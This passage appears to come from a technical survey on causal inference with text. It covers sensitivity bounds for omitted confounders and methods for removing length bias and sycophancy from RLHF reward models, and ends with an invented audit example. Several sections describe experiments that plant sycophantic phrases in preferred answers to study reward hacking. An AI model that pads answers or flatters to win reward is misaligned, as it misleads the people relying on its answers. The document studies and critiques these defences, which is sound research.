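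$$|\tau_B - \tau| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

The analyst can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data. Lin and colleagues call $\sigma^2$ the fidelity metric. It is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the treatment and $B$:

$$\sigma^2 = E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid T,B])^2\big].$$

The overlap metric, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight that texts get under inverse propensity weighting. For the effect averaged over the texts in the study, with propensity score $e(B)$,

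$$\nu^2 = E\left[\frac{1}{e(B)\,(1-e(B))}\right].$$

Smaller values are better for both. If every propensity score is 0.5, $\nu^2$ is 4, and if every score is 0.01, it is 101.

The analyst has to choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which describe the omitted features. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that these features would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which $\nu^2$ would rise if the analyst added these features to $B$, so it is large when they are strongly related to the treatment.

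Suppose readers rate letters on a five-point scale, and polite letters score 0.30 points higher after adjustment. If $\sigma$ is 1 point and the propensity scores are all 0.3 or 0.7, then $\sigma\nu$ is about 2.2. With $C_Y = C_D = 0.3$, the bias is at most 2.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.20, so the true effect lies between about 0.10 and 0.50. With $C_Y = C_D = 0.4$, the bias could be as large as 0.35, and the range includes zero.

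The robustness value marks the point where the range reaches zero:

$$RV = \frac{|\tau_B|}{\sigma\nu} = \frac{0.30}{2.2} \approx 0.14.$$

Omitted features can reverse the sign of the effect only if the product $C_Y C_D$ exceeds 0.14, for example if $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both above 0.37.

Other papers define the robustness value differently, so their figures aren't comparable with this one. The version from Chernozhukov and colleagues also allows for sampling error. If the estimate of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.08, its one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit is about 0.17 before accounting for bias. A product of about 0.08 would then be enough to bring that limit to zero.

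The bound also assumes the worst case for the correlation, $\rho$, between the errors that omitting features causes in the predicted outcomes and in the weights. The exact formula for the bias includes this correlation, and Lin and colleagues in effect set it to 1. If it were 0.5, the range at $C_Y = C_D = 0.4$ would be 0.12 to 0.48, which excludes zero.

The worst case can occur, though, as it does in the earlier world B, where the 10-point gap in approval between polite texts and the others comes entirely from warmth. Without adjustment, $\sigma\nu$ is 0.99 and the robustness value is 0.10. Warmth explains only 3 percent of the remaining variation in approval, but adding it would raise $\nu^2$ by a third. Its product $C_Y C_D$ is 0.10, exactly enough to account for the whole effect. The robustness value is also 0.10 in world A, where politeness causes the gap, because the recorded data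 are the same.

$C_D$ is hard to judge directly. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to derive a limit on it from a more familiar quantity, the odds of treatment. If knowing the omitted features never changes the odds that a letter is polite by more than a factor of $\Lambda$, then

$$C_D^2 \le \frac{(\Lambda-1)^2}{\Lambda}\left(1-\frac{3}{\nu^2}\right).$$

In the ratings example, features that change the odds by at most a factor of two have a $C_D$ of no more than about 0.43. They would have to explain about 10 percent of the remaining variation in ratings to bring the lower end of the range to zero.

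### The trade-off between fidelity and overlap

A richer representation usually predicts the outcome better, which lowers $\sigma$. It may also come closer to encoding the treatment (the "confounder trap" of Neubrander and colleagues), which raises $\nu$. Suppose an embedding lowered $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.9 but raised $\nu$ from 2.2 to 5. Then $\sigma\nu$ would roughly double, from 2.2 to 4.5, and the robustness value would fall to 0.07. The embedding's estimate isn't necessarily more biased, though, because the embedding also omits less information, which should make $C_Y$ and $C_D$ smaller.

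Lin and colleagues studied the trade-off using Amazon reviews. They replaced the number of readers who voted each review helpful with a simulated number, so that they would know the true effects. The simulated votes depended on ten categories of words plus random noise. They treated each category in turn as the feature of interest and adjusted for two to nine of the others.

When the votes were a linear function of the categories, adjusting for more of them brought the estimates closer to the truth. $\sigma^2$ fell, $\nu^2$ generally rose, and the robustness value increased overall. The estimates improved unevenly, and for four of the features they got no closer until the adjustment included about five categories.

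In a nonlinear version, adding categories eventually seemed to do harm. When the feature was internet slang, the robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories and then dropped sharply. The estimate began to move away from the truth around there too, although its confidence intervals still included the true effect. Adding the last category made $\nu^2$ jump. Lin and colleagues suggest that six categories may be best here.

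Choosing a representation just because it has the highest robustness value would be risky. The estimated effect is in the numerator of that value, so a confounder that inflates the estimate also makes the estimate look more robust.

### Two weight-loss drugs on Reddit

For a test on real data, Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts about the drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide. The data come from *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to find relevant posts and extract which drug each writer took and whether they lost at least 5 percent of their body weight. The treatment is the drug, and the post only records what happened, so this study tests methods of adjusting for text, not the effect of a text on its readers.

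In a clinical trial, the share of patients who lost that much weight was 10.1 percentage points higher with tirzepatide. The unadjusted estimate from Reddit was −33.6 points. Dhawan and colleagues got 9.1 points after adjustment, but they had used this comparison to choose their method's settings.

Lin and colleagues tried representations ranging from simple word categories to large embeddings. Nearly all gave positive estimates, but every 95 percent confidence interval included both the trial's effect and zero. The data therefore couldn't show which drug worked better, let alone which representation was best.

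Greater complexity didn't always worsen overlap. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap (the largest $\nu^2$), but two other embeddings with the same number of dimensions had much better overlap. Fidelity hardly varied. The estimate closest to the trial came from SenteCon-Empath, which uses a language model to score posts on named categories such as exercise and healing. It also had one of the two highest robustness values, but the second-closest estimate had only a middling one.

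To judge whether the SenteCon-Empath estimate was robust in absolute terms, Lin and colleagues omitted information from the representation. They removed the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing one at a time, refitted the models and calculated the $C_Y$ and $C_D$ of each omission. No single omission was strong enough to bring the lower bound on the effect to zero. They then masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. This removed much more explanatory power, but the lower bound stayed positive.

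They conclude that the estimate is robust, though noisy. The lower bound allows for omitted features but not for sampling error, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero even before allowing for omitted features. The robustness value is therefore zero if the analyst requires that interval to exclude zero.

Writers often say in the unmasked posts how much weight they lost, so a representation of those posts may contain the outcome. Adjusting for the outcome can bias the estimate, and the bound doesn't cover this bias because it applies only to what $B$ leaves out.

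### When the overlap estimate is negative

For several representations of the Reddit posts, the estimate of $\nu^2$ was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. This can happen because the estimator is a difference. If $\hat e$ is the estimated propensity score and $w$ the resulting weight, then

$$\hat\nu^2 = 2 \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{\hat e(1-\hat e)} \;-\; \text{average of } w^2.$$

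With correct scores, the two averages are about equal and the formula gives $\nu^2$. Small errors in the scores largely cancel, but large ones don't. Suppose 5 percent of letters are polite, but a classifier gives every letter a 2 percent chance of being polite. The true $\nu^2$ is 21, but the estimate is 2 × 51 − 126 = −24, so the bound requires the square root of a negative number.

A small positive estimate of $\nu^2$ is more dangerous because it looks valid. If 4 percent of the letters were polite, the same classifier would give an estimate of about 1 when the true value is 26, and the range of possible bias would be five times too narrow. An analyst can catch this error because $\nu^2$ is at least 4 for either of the averages that Lin and colleagues use, so any lower estimate means the weights are wrong.

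Lin and colleagues describe the negative values as small and attribute them to noise. But one came from a compressed version of the RoBERTa embedding, and they report that compression improved RoBERTa's overlap and robustness value. When $\hat\nu^2$ is negative, the formula gives no meaningful robustness value to compare.

### Calibrating on features that someone measured

Omitting known features gives the analyst a sense of scale, but unknown features may be stronger. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), which uses the same kind of bound, stresses that these benchmarks don't limit the actual confounder unless we make the strong assumption that it resembles the measured variables. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also warns that they can't rule out confounding.

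Removing one feature at a time can be especially misleading with text, where many features overlap. If "please" and "thank you" always occur together, removing either one loses no information, so both look unimportant. In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) discuss removing groups of similar variables together. They also warn that researchers could choose weak benchmarks to make a result look robust, and that most analyses ignore the uncertainty in the benchmarks. Their method assumes that unmeasured confounding is at most a stated multiple of measured confounding, and includes that uncertainty in the result.

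Simple benchmarking can mislead even when the hidden variable has exactly the same properties as a measured one. In a simulation of this case in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), it greatly underestimated the hidden variable's influence. A more formal procedure corrected the underestimate.

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tested sensitivity analysis against an experiment. Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random group of devices, while other users could choose to turn it on. In the experiment, the feature reduced the probability of the outcome it targeted by 43 percentage points. Among users who chose for themselves, the best estimate was a reduction of 54 points. This biased estimate looked very robust by Young and Dillon's measure. A hidden confounder would have had to explain about 74.8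 percent of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to bring the estimate to zero. For a second outcome, where the estimate matched the experiment, the figure was only 1.31 percent.

The sensitivity analysis correctly indicated the sign of the first effect, which was too large for a modest confounder to eliminate, but it understated the size of the error. The measured characteristics barely predicted the targeted outcome, so Young and Dillon used the strongest confounder they had found for the second outcome as a benchmark. A hidden confounder of that strength would have moved the estimate by about 1 point, but the actual error was 11 points. Similarly, if a representation of a text barely predicts how readers respond, removing parts of it won't show how strong an omitted feature could be.

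Young and Dillon recommend also testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. In the ratings example, if politeness is worth the effort only when it adds at least 0.10 points, the threshold for $C_Y C_D$ falls from 0.14 to (0.30 − 0.10)/2.2, or 0.09.

### Why a stated bound is still useful

The bound replaces one untestable assumption with a weaker one, since nobody knows $C_Y$ and $C_D$. An analyst who reports 0.30 as the causal effect, with no bound, is assuming that the bias from omitted features is exactly zero. Assuming instead that the product of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ is at most 0.09 is easier to believe, and it still implies a positive effect. Critics can also dispute that specific number.

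Researchers can sometimes estimate that number from what they know about the subject. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that being eligible for a 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan, increased people's net financial assets by about $9,000. This estimate could be biased because employers who offer these plans also differ in how much they contribute to them. Chernozhukov and colleagues used the usual limits on those contributions to work out how much of the variation in assets the contributions could explain, and they made a similar allowance for eligibility. The resulting bias was at most about $4,200, which left an effect of at least $4,800, or about $2,500 after allowing for sampling error. A confounder as strong as income could have overturned the result, but they argue that a hidden characteristic of employers is unlikely to influence people's choice of job that much.

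Such knowledge is harder to get for text. Researchers have to judge which values are plausible for features that nobody has named, and few texts have a feature that everyone would agree is the strongest influence on readers, as income is for job choice.

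## What causal reward models assume

Deconfounded reward models are designed to remove confounding before a language model trains on their scores, whereas an analyst who reports a bound accepts that some may remain. The main concern is within-text confounding, such as a learned preference for length. The four approaches below restrict what the reward model can use from the answer itself. They don't need an instrument, and unlike the methods for clicks, they don't correct for which users react.

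### Penalising dependence on a named feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, ask the developer to name the spurious feature $S$, for example length. Let $y(s)$ be the answer as it would have been with $S = s$. The reward is counterfactually invariant to $S$ if

$$r(x, y(s)) = r(x, y(s')) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

Training for this directly would take pairs of answers that differ only in length, which Wang and colleagues consider very hard to produce. They settle for making the reward statistically independent of length, which needs only ordinary data. The developer sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty to the usual preference loss, $L_{\text{pref}}$:

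$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

Wang and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition" for invariance, so a reward can be independent of length and still respond to it. But independence is necessary only if the content of answers is unrelated to their length, as their causal diagram assumes. Suppose 70 percent of long answers and 40 percent of short ones are correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not use length, yet it averages 0.7 on long answers and 0.4 on short ones, so it incurs a penalty. A reward model could equalise the averages by deducting 0.3 from every long answer, but it would then score a short answer above an equally correct long one. A developer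 with an answer key can check whether correctness and length are related, but most prompts have no answer key.

A variant called the conditional model applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. This helps if the better answer usually wins. It can cause a different problem if raters like length for its own sake. Long answers can then win with weaker content, so length and quality would be related among the chosen answers even if they were unrelated overall.

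To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer 80 percent of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. They trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 percent of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent and the conditional variant to 19.78 percent. Because the phrase was four times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, even a reward for correctness alone would have been statistically dependent on it across all answers, though not within the chosen group or within the rejected group. This may be why the conditional variant did better.

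The experiment tested whether the penalty suppresses a phrase the researchers had planted, but it couldn't show that the phrase deserved no reward. The phrase, "Yes, you are right," was true in every prompt of this type because the user's guess was always correct.

Another test used reviews filtered so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional variant nearly eliminated the measured bias and raised accuracy to at least 97 percent. On IMDB film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74 percent to about 59 percent. The simpler penalty raised average accuracy to 88 percent. A model can therefore have a low bias score even though it has lost much of the information it needs to make accurate predictions.

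Reward models with a larger $\lambda$ ranked shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as less length bias, but the ranking would change in the same way if the penalty lowered the scores of answers with useful detail.

### Training on rewritten answers

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to produce the pairs that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer. Some rewrites change the length and are meant to keep the meaning, while others change facts or detail and keep the length roughly the same.

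The method relies on three stated assumptions. The first is that an answer consists of content and length, which affect the reward only through the text. The second is that a rewriter can change one and preserve the other. The third is that when two answers have about the same length, any difference in the reward model's preference reflects the quality of their content.

The procedure starts by discarding the original preference labels and having a reference reward model choose between answers $A$ and $B$. Suppose it prefers $A$, the longer one. GPT-4o-mini shortens $A$ to about the length of $B$, which gives $A'$. If the reference model now prefers $B$, its preference has flipped. A comparison counts as biased if more than half of such rewrites, of either answer, produce a flip. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 comparisons (47 percent) were biased. For these, Kim and colleagues train a new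 reward model to prefer $B$ to $A'$, and to prefer $A$ to $A''$, a version of $A$ with the same length and worse content. The intended ranking is

$$A'' < A' = A < B.$$

A flip shows length bias only if $A'$ kept the content of $A$. If the rewrite dropped a safety warning, the reference model may have switched correctly, and the 47 percent could include many such cases. A classifier checked the rewrites and rejected fewer than 1 percent, so either nearly all of them kept the content or the classifier passed some that it should have rejected.

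The new label may still be right in such a case, since $A'$ without the warning may be worse than $B$. The labels depend more on the assumption that a reward model scores responses on content once their lengths match. That reward model is the same kind of model the method is meant to correct, and it may give higher scores to flattery or a confident tone at any length. A developer could test this by changing only the tone and checking whether the score changes.

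The comparisons of $A$ with $A''$ also add a possible confounder. The original always beats the rewrite, so the new model could do well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. RATE avoids this by comparing two rewrites.

Kim and colleagues tested the new model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They used only comparisons in which the preferred answer was much shorter. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. On RewardBench-1, a general test of reward models, it rose from 48.6 to 50.6 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on both. The new model had stopped systematically favouring long answers, but these results give little evidence that its scores depended on content instead. The Chatbot Arena test also can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent.

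The results for language models trained on the reward were better. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the length-controlled win rate against a larger chatbot rose from 18.97 to 37.18 percent, and the average answer became 45 percent shorter. Length control adjusts the win rate for length, so it assumes that length has no value of its own. The ordinary win rate rose by less, from 28.45 to 32.55 percent. These results are evidence that the training was useful, but they don't test whether the rewrites preserved content. To test that, people would have to read $A$ and $A'$ side by side.

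### Splitting the representation with an adversary

Developers can't name every spurious feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method that doesn't ask them to. (They call it CausalRM, but it is unrelated to the method of that name for clicks and upvotes.)

A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding $h$. An encoder then splits $h$ into $z_c$, 128 numbers meant to hold the causes of human preference, and $z_n$, 512 numbers meant to hold everything else. The reward is a linear function of $z_c$ alone. An adversary tries to predict preferences from $z_n$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Training solves

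$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 K_n - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's preference loss. $K_c$ and $K_n$ limit how much information each part holds, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises errors in reconstructing $h$ from the two parts together.

This objective sorts features by whether they predict preferences in the training data. Suppose longer answers win 65 percent of comparisons only because they tend to be correct. An adversary that could recover length from $z_n$ would predict the winner better than chance, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from the "non-causal" part. If length still improves predictions when added to the rest of $z_c$, the preference loss pushes the encoder to put it in the "causal" part. The limit on information in $z_c$ discourages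 features that don't improve the prediction, but a confounder usually does improve it.

Yang and colleagues prove that $z_c$ can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, meaning that the learned version holds exactly the same information, under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, such as websites whose writers differ in how much they pad but not in how good their answers are. The learned $z_c$ must have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward. But the training objective doesn't refer to environments or make the distribution of $z_c$ the same across them, so the theorem doesn't show that this training procedure finds the causes of preference. They acknowledge that recovering true causes from purely observational preference data remains an open problem in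 general.

The experiments are more encouraging than the objective suggests. In one, Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of chosen answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, each answer had the prefix with probability 0.3, whether or not it was the better one. Compared with training and testing on clean data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and theirs lost 1.7. The difference is large given that only 21 percent of the test pairs had the prefix on the losing answer alone. The prefix predicted preferences in training, so the adversary did not push the encoder to keep it out of $z_c$. The limits on information may have mattered more, since accuracy fell from 70.6 to 46.0 percent without them.

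They also edited the final answers of maths solutions and left the reasoning unchanged. When an edit made a correct answer wrong, their model's reward fell in 86.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for the standard model. This test could have refuted the claim that the reward responds to correctness, and in about one case in seven the reward did not fall. The test does not show whether $z_c$ also contains spurious features.

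To measure the effect of length, they compared average rewards for correct solutions of different lengths. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty. Comparing only correct solutions is fairer than comparing all answers because it holds correctness fixed. But long and short solutions can still differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem, and those differences could hide an effect of length.

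### Recovering the relevant features by theorem

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, start from the theory. They first consider a developer who has a surrogate $S$, a measured stand-in for the spurious features, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Each text comes from hidden features $z_c$, which are independent of $S$, and $z_n$, which depend on it. Their theorem states that $z_c$ can be recovered up to an invertible transformation if the hidden features can be worked out exactly from the text, the fitted model matches the distribution of the data, and $S$ affects $z_n$ in a sufficiently rich way. Formally, for every event $A$ of positive probability that can't be described using $z_c$ alone, there must be two values of the surrogate with

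$$P(A \mid S = s_1) \ne P(A \mid S = s_2).$$

The proof is by contradiction. The learned representation has the same distribution at every value of $S$. If it depended on $z_n$, some event defined by the representation would also involve $z_n$, and the probability of that event would have to change with $S$.

The condition on events is much stronger than it looks. Ng and colleagues say that two values of $S$ can be enough, but the condition can fail when $S$ records whether an answer contains a phrase. If warmth averages 4 in answers with the phrase and 6 in answers without it, with the same bell-shaped spread, then warmth is equally likely to fall between 4 and 6 in both groups, which violates the condition. A representation that records how far warmth is from 5 would be independent of the phrase but still depend on warmth. Events that violate the condition exist whenever the surrogate has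 finitely many values and the spurious features are continuous. The theorem of Yang and colleagues has the same condition, with environments in place of values of $S$, so it has the same problem. Completeness created a similar difficulty for instruments with few values.

Ng and colleagues also define the features worth keeping as those independent of $S$. If correct answers tend to be longer and $S$ is length, correctness counts as spurious under this definition, which is the same problem the penalty has.

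Their other theorem needs no surrogate and relies on differences between the people who label the data. Labeller $k$ uses a subset $A_k$ of the hidden features and assigns the reward

$$R_k = w_k \cdot z_{A_k} + \text{noise}.$$

The theorem recovers the features that all labellers share, under four conditions:

- The distribution of a labeller's rewards determines its parameters, as it does with normally distributed noise.
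- The hidden features vary in every direction, so none is a fixed combination of the others.
- The labellers' weights also vary in every direction, which takes at least as many labellers as features.
- Among labellers who use the same features, the weights vary enough that no combination of those features always cancels out.

Ng and colleagues also assume that every labeller uses all the relevant features and that no spurious feature influences every labeller, so the features all labellers share are the relevant ones. They point out that a spurious feature everyone relies on would be indistinguishable from a true cause. The method keeps tone if a confident tone impresses every labeller, and it drops factual accuracy if even one labeller never checks facts. A company that knows who labelled each answer could look for such cases by sending every labeller rewritten answers that differ in tone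 or accuracy, though it could test only the features it thought of.

The experiments cover only the case with a surrogate. On simulated data, the learned and true features predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The simulated data had the assumed structure by design, so this result tests the algorithm, not whether real texts have that structure. On text, Ng and colleagues varied how strongly a planted cue was related to the right answer and reported the worst accuracy across settings. For sycophancy, their method scored 0.63, compared with 0.47 for a standard reward model and 0.54 for the penalty of Wang and colleagues. For shoe reviews in which colour or size predicted the sentiment, the figures were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.34. Random rewards scored 0.49 in both tests.

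Separating the features explains only a small part of the accuracy gain on the shoe reviews. A reward model that used all the learned features, including the supposedly spurious ones, had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the original text embedding. Most of the gain therefore came from the new representation. The separation mattered more for bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15, where 0 means no detectable bias.

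### Who decides which features are spurious

Kim and colleagues suggest that length bias may come from spurious correlations in the data, but they also cite evidence that human raters often prefer longer answers even when the content is the same. If that evidence is right, length does cause preferences, and an accurate causal model of the raters would include it. The same is true of flattery if it makes raters prefer an answer.

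Calling length spurious can mean that it has no effect on people's choices, or that it has an effect but shouldn't. Researchers can test the first claim by showing people padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. The second is a judgement about what a good answer is, and a developer who acts on it overrules the raters. Overruling them may be right, but a causal method can't be used to determine whether it is. Wang and colleagues say that their method learns "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes.

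Only some of these judgements are easy. In one discrimination test that Wang and colleagues used, a model decides whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. Hardly anyone would want race to affect the answer, but doctors may have medical reasons to consider age.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal definition. Let $R$ be how good an answer really is, and let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be the features on the developer's list. Feature $i$ is spurious if it says nothing more about quality once the prompt and the other features are known:

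$$E[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = E[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \ne i}].$$

Whether a feature is relevant or spurious depends on what else is on the list. Suppose a developer lists only correctness and length, and longer answers more often contain a worked example that users need. Among correct answers, the longer ones are better on average, so length is relevant. If the developer adds worked examples to the list, length may add no further information and become spurious, although neither the answers nor the users have changed. Lamparth and colleagues also note that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are causally relevant. The data record which answer people chose, but not $R$.

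If longer answers win 70 percent of comparisons, the extra words might be padding that impresses hurried raters or steps that a beginner needs. Data on length and choices look the same either way. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Thorough explanations tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for more detail.

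Removing too much of a feature's influence can make a reward model less accurate. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school maths questions with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An older model rewarded verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised it, and so were more likely to rank an incorrect answer above a correct one if the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues consider a model unbiased if length makes no difference to its rewards when correctness is held fixed. Rewards may still vary with length across answers that differ in correctness. A developer can test a model against that standard on maths questions, but has to choose another standard for advice or essays.

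*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead uses the reasons raters give for their choices to direct the reward model towards the features that matter to them. This lets the people whose preferences are being modelled decide which features should count. But someone swayed by length or flattery is unlikely to give that as the reason, so stated reasons are better evidence of what people think should count than of what influenced them.

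### What accuracy on shifted data shows

A developer might concede that the theorems don't apply, but argue that a reward model has perhaps stopped relying on shortcuts if it predicts preferences well on data unlike its training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* makes a stronger claim, calling accuracy on such data "a reliable binary detector of causal disentanglement".

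Accuracy on shifted data is evidence about features whose relationship with preferences changes with the shift. Suppose one reward model uses only correctness and predicts 70 percent of choices everywhere. Another also uses length, and predicts 75 percent where people favour long answers and 65 percent where they favour short ones. If people favour long answers in both the training data and the shifted data, the model that uses length scores higher on the shifted data. It would score lower only if the shift reversed the preference for length.

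The planted prefixes are informative because the researchers know which relationship they changed. Ordinary shifted benchmarks are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues' reward model beat the standard one by 2.6 percentage points on both shifted maths data (85.6 against 83.0 percent) and shifted dialogue (62.3 against 59.7 percent). But it also did better on the unshifted data, by 2.2 and 1.7 points respectively, so most of its advantage may come from being a better model overall. Nobody measured which features had changed their relationship with preferences.

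The results are still some evidence that the method kept the features people care about, since discarding them would probably have lowered accuracy on several of these data sets. Higher accuracy is a good reason for a developer to choose a reward model for similar data, whatever explains it. It is a weaker reason to trust the model's scores on the new kinds of answers that a language model will write after training on those scores.

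Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores, which matters in training. In the standard setup, the best language model for a reward $r$ writes answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. Suppose two reward models both prefer a long answer to a short one, by 0.1 points and by 3 points. They agree on every such comparison, so their accuracy is the same. With $\beta = 1$, the first multiplies the odds of the long answer by 1.1 and the second multiplies them by 20.

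Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score on a fixed distribution of answers can distinguish a method that removed a bias from one that moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. This limit also applies to a shifted benchmark, because it is still a fixed distribution of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to show that it had succeeded.

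## Auditing a deconfounded reward before training on it

A developer can check the assumptions behind a reward one by one, even though a benchmark score can't show whether the reward is free of a bias. Suppose a company has fitted a reward model to 10,000 comparisons, and the model's makers describe it as free of length bias. (The example and its numbers are invented.) In every comparison, an annotator chooses between a longer and a shorter answer to the same prompt, and the longer answer wins 63 percent of the time. The makers say this is because longer answers are usually more complete. They believe that annotators care about completeness and hardly at all about length, and that the reward depends on the two in the same way.

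The company has to check how length affects annotators' choices as well as the reward. If annotators value length for its own sake, a reward that ignores length discards something they want. In the check on annotators, the treatment is whether the first answer on the screen is longer, and the outcome is whether annotators choose it. They choose it 63 percent of the time when it is longer and 37 percent when it is shorter, a raw difference of 26 points.

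### Assignment and overlap

The company's software assigned each pair to an annotator at random, so there is no confounding between annotators and pairs. It also showed the two answers in random order. The longer answer came first in 5,060 of the 10,000 judged pairs. The expected number is 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so $z$ is 1.2, which is consistent with random order. Annotators skipped another 100 pairs, but these barely matter, because the raw difference would lie between 24.8 and 26.7 points whatever the annotators had chosen in them.

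To check overlap, the company first represents each pair by the embeddings of its two answers. A classifier that predicts from them which answer is longer gets 30 of 5,000 new pairs wrong (0.6 percent). By the bound on classifier error, at most 6 percent of pairs can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, or about 9 percent allowing for chance. Overlap therefore fails with the embeddings, and the company stops using them.

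It then asks graders which answer in each pair is more complete. The more complete answer is the longer one in 8,000 pairs and the shorter one in 2,000, so the propensity scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and overlap is fine. The longer answer wins 70 percent of the time when it is more complete and 35 percent when it is less complete. The shorter answer therefore wins 65 percent of the time when it is more complete and 30 percent when it is less complete. At either level of completeness, length adds 5 points (with an interval from 2.7 to 7.3), and completeness accounts for the other 21.

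### Other features and rewriting

Someone reads a few dozen pairs and notices that longer answers include a worked example more often. The company then codes this feature in all the pairs. Only the longer answer has an example in 25 percent of pairs, and only the shorter one does in 12.5 percent. Having the only example raises an answer's chance of winning by 12 points. The 12.5-point difference therefore adds 12 × 0.125 = 1.5 points to the longer answer's win rate and takes 1.5 from the shorter one's, which explains 3 of the remaining 5 points. The estimate falls to 2, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.3. Overlap still holds, with propensity scores from 0.11 to 0.89. Adjusting for completeness alone was not enough, and the next person to read the pairs may notice another confounder.

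The company then tests the reward itself by applying double rewriting to 500 answers. The longer versions score 0.04 points higher than the shorter ones, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 51 percent. Graders compare the versions and find that the shorter one has lost a necessary step in 6 percent of pairs. Less complete answers score about 0.7 points lower on this reward, so the lost steps alone would produce a gap of 0.06 × 0.7 ≈ 0.04. The rewriter's errors depend on the direction of the rewrite, but they are small, and after correcting for them the company finds no sign of length bias. It repeats the test for confident tone and list formatting, in case the makers moved the bias to another feature, and finds no gap above 0.1.

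### Sensitivity and the verdicts

The company decided before the audit that it would object to the reward if length were worth 10 points or more to annotators. The robustness value isn't much use here because it measures the distance from zero, and zero is the result the makers want. The company instead asks how strong an omitted feature would have to be to hide an effect of 10 points behind an estimate of 2. In this data set $\sigma\nu$ is about 1.2, so

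$$C_Y C_D \ge \frac{0.10-0.02}{1.2} \approx 0.067.$$

The company can calculate the same product for worked examples by leaving them out, which gives 0.049. Another feature as strong as worked examples could bias the estimate by up to 6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from −4 to 8. Sampling error raises the upper end to about 10, which leaves no margin. The bound also doesn't cover mistakes in the completeness grades. Lin and colleagues warn that errors in measuring the feature of interest can add bias.

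| Assumption | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators are unrelated to the pairs they rate | Random assignment, 100 skipped pairs | Secured by design |
| The length labels are right | Word counts | Secured by design |
| Overlap, given the embeddings | Classifier error of 0.6% | Refuted |
| Overlap, given completeness and examples | Propensity scores from 0.11 to 0.89 | Tested and not refuted |
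| Completeness is sufficient | Examples explain 3 of the remaining 5 points | Refuted |
| Completeness and examples are sufficient | Bound on omitted features only | Merely assumed |
| Rewriting errors don't depend on direction | Shorter versions lose a step in 6% of pairs | Refuted, with a small error |
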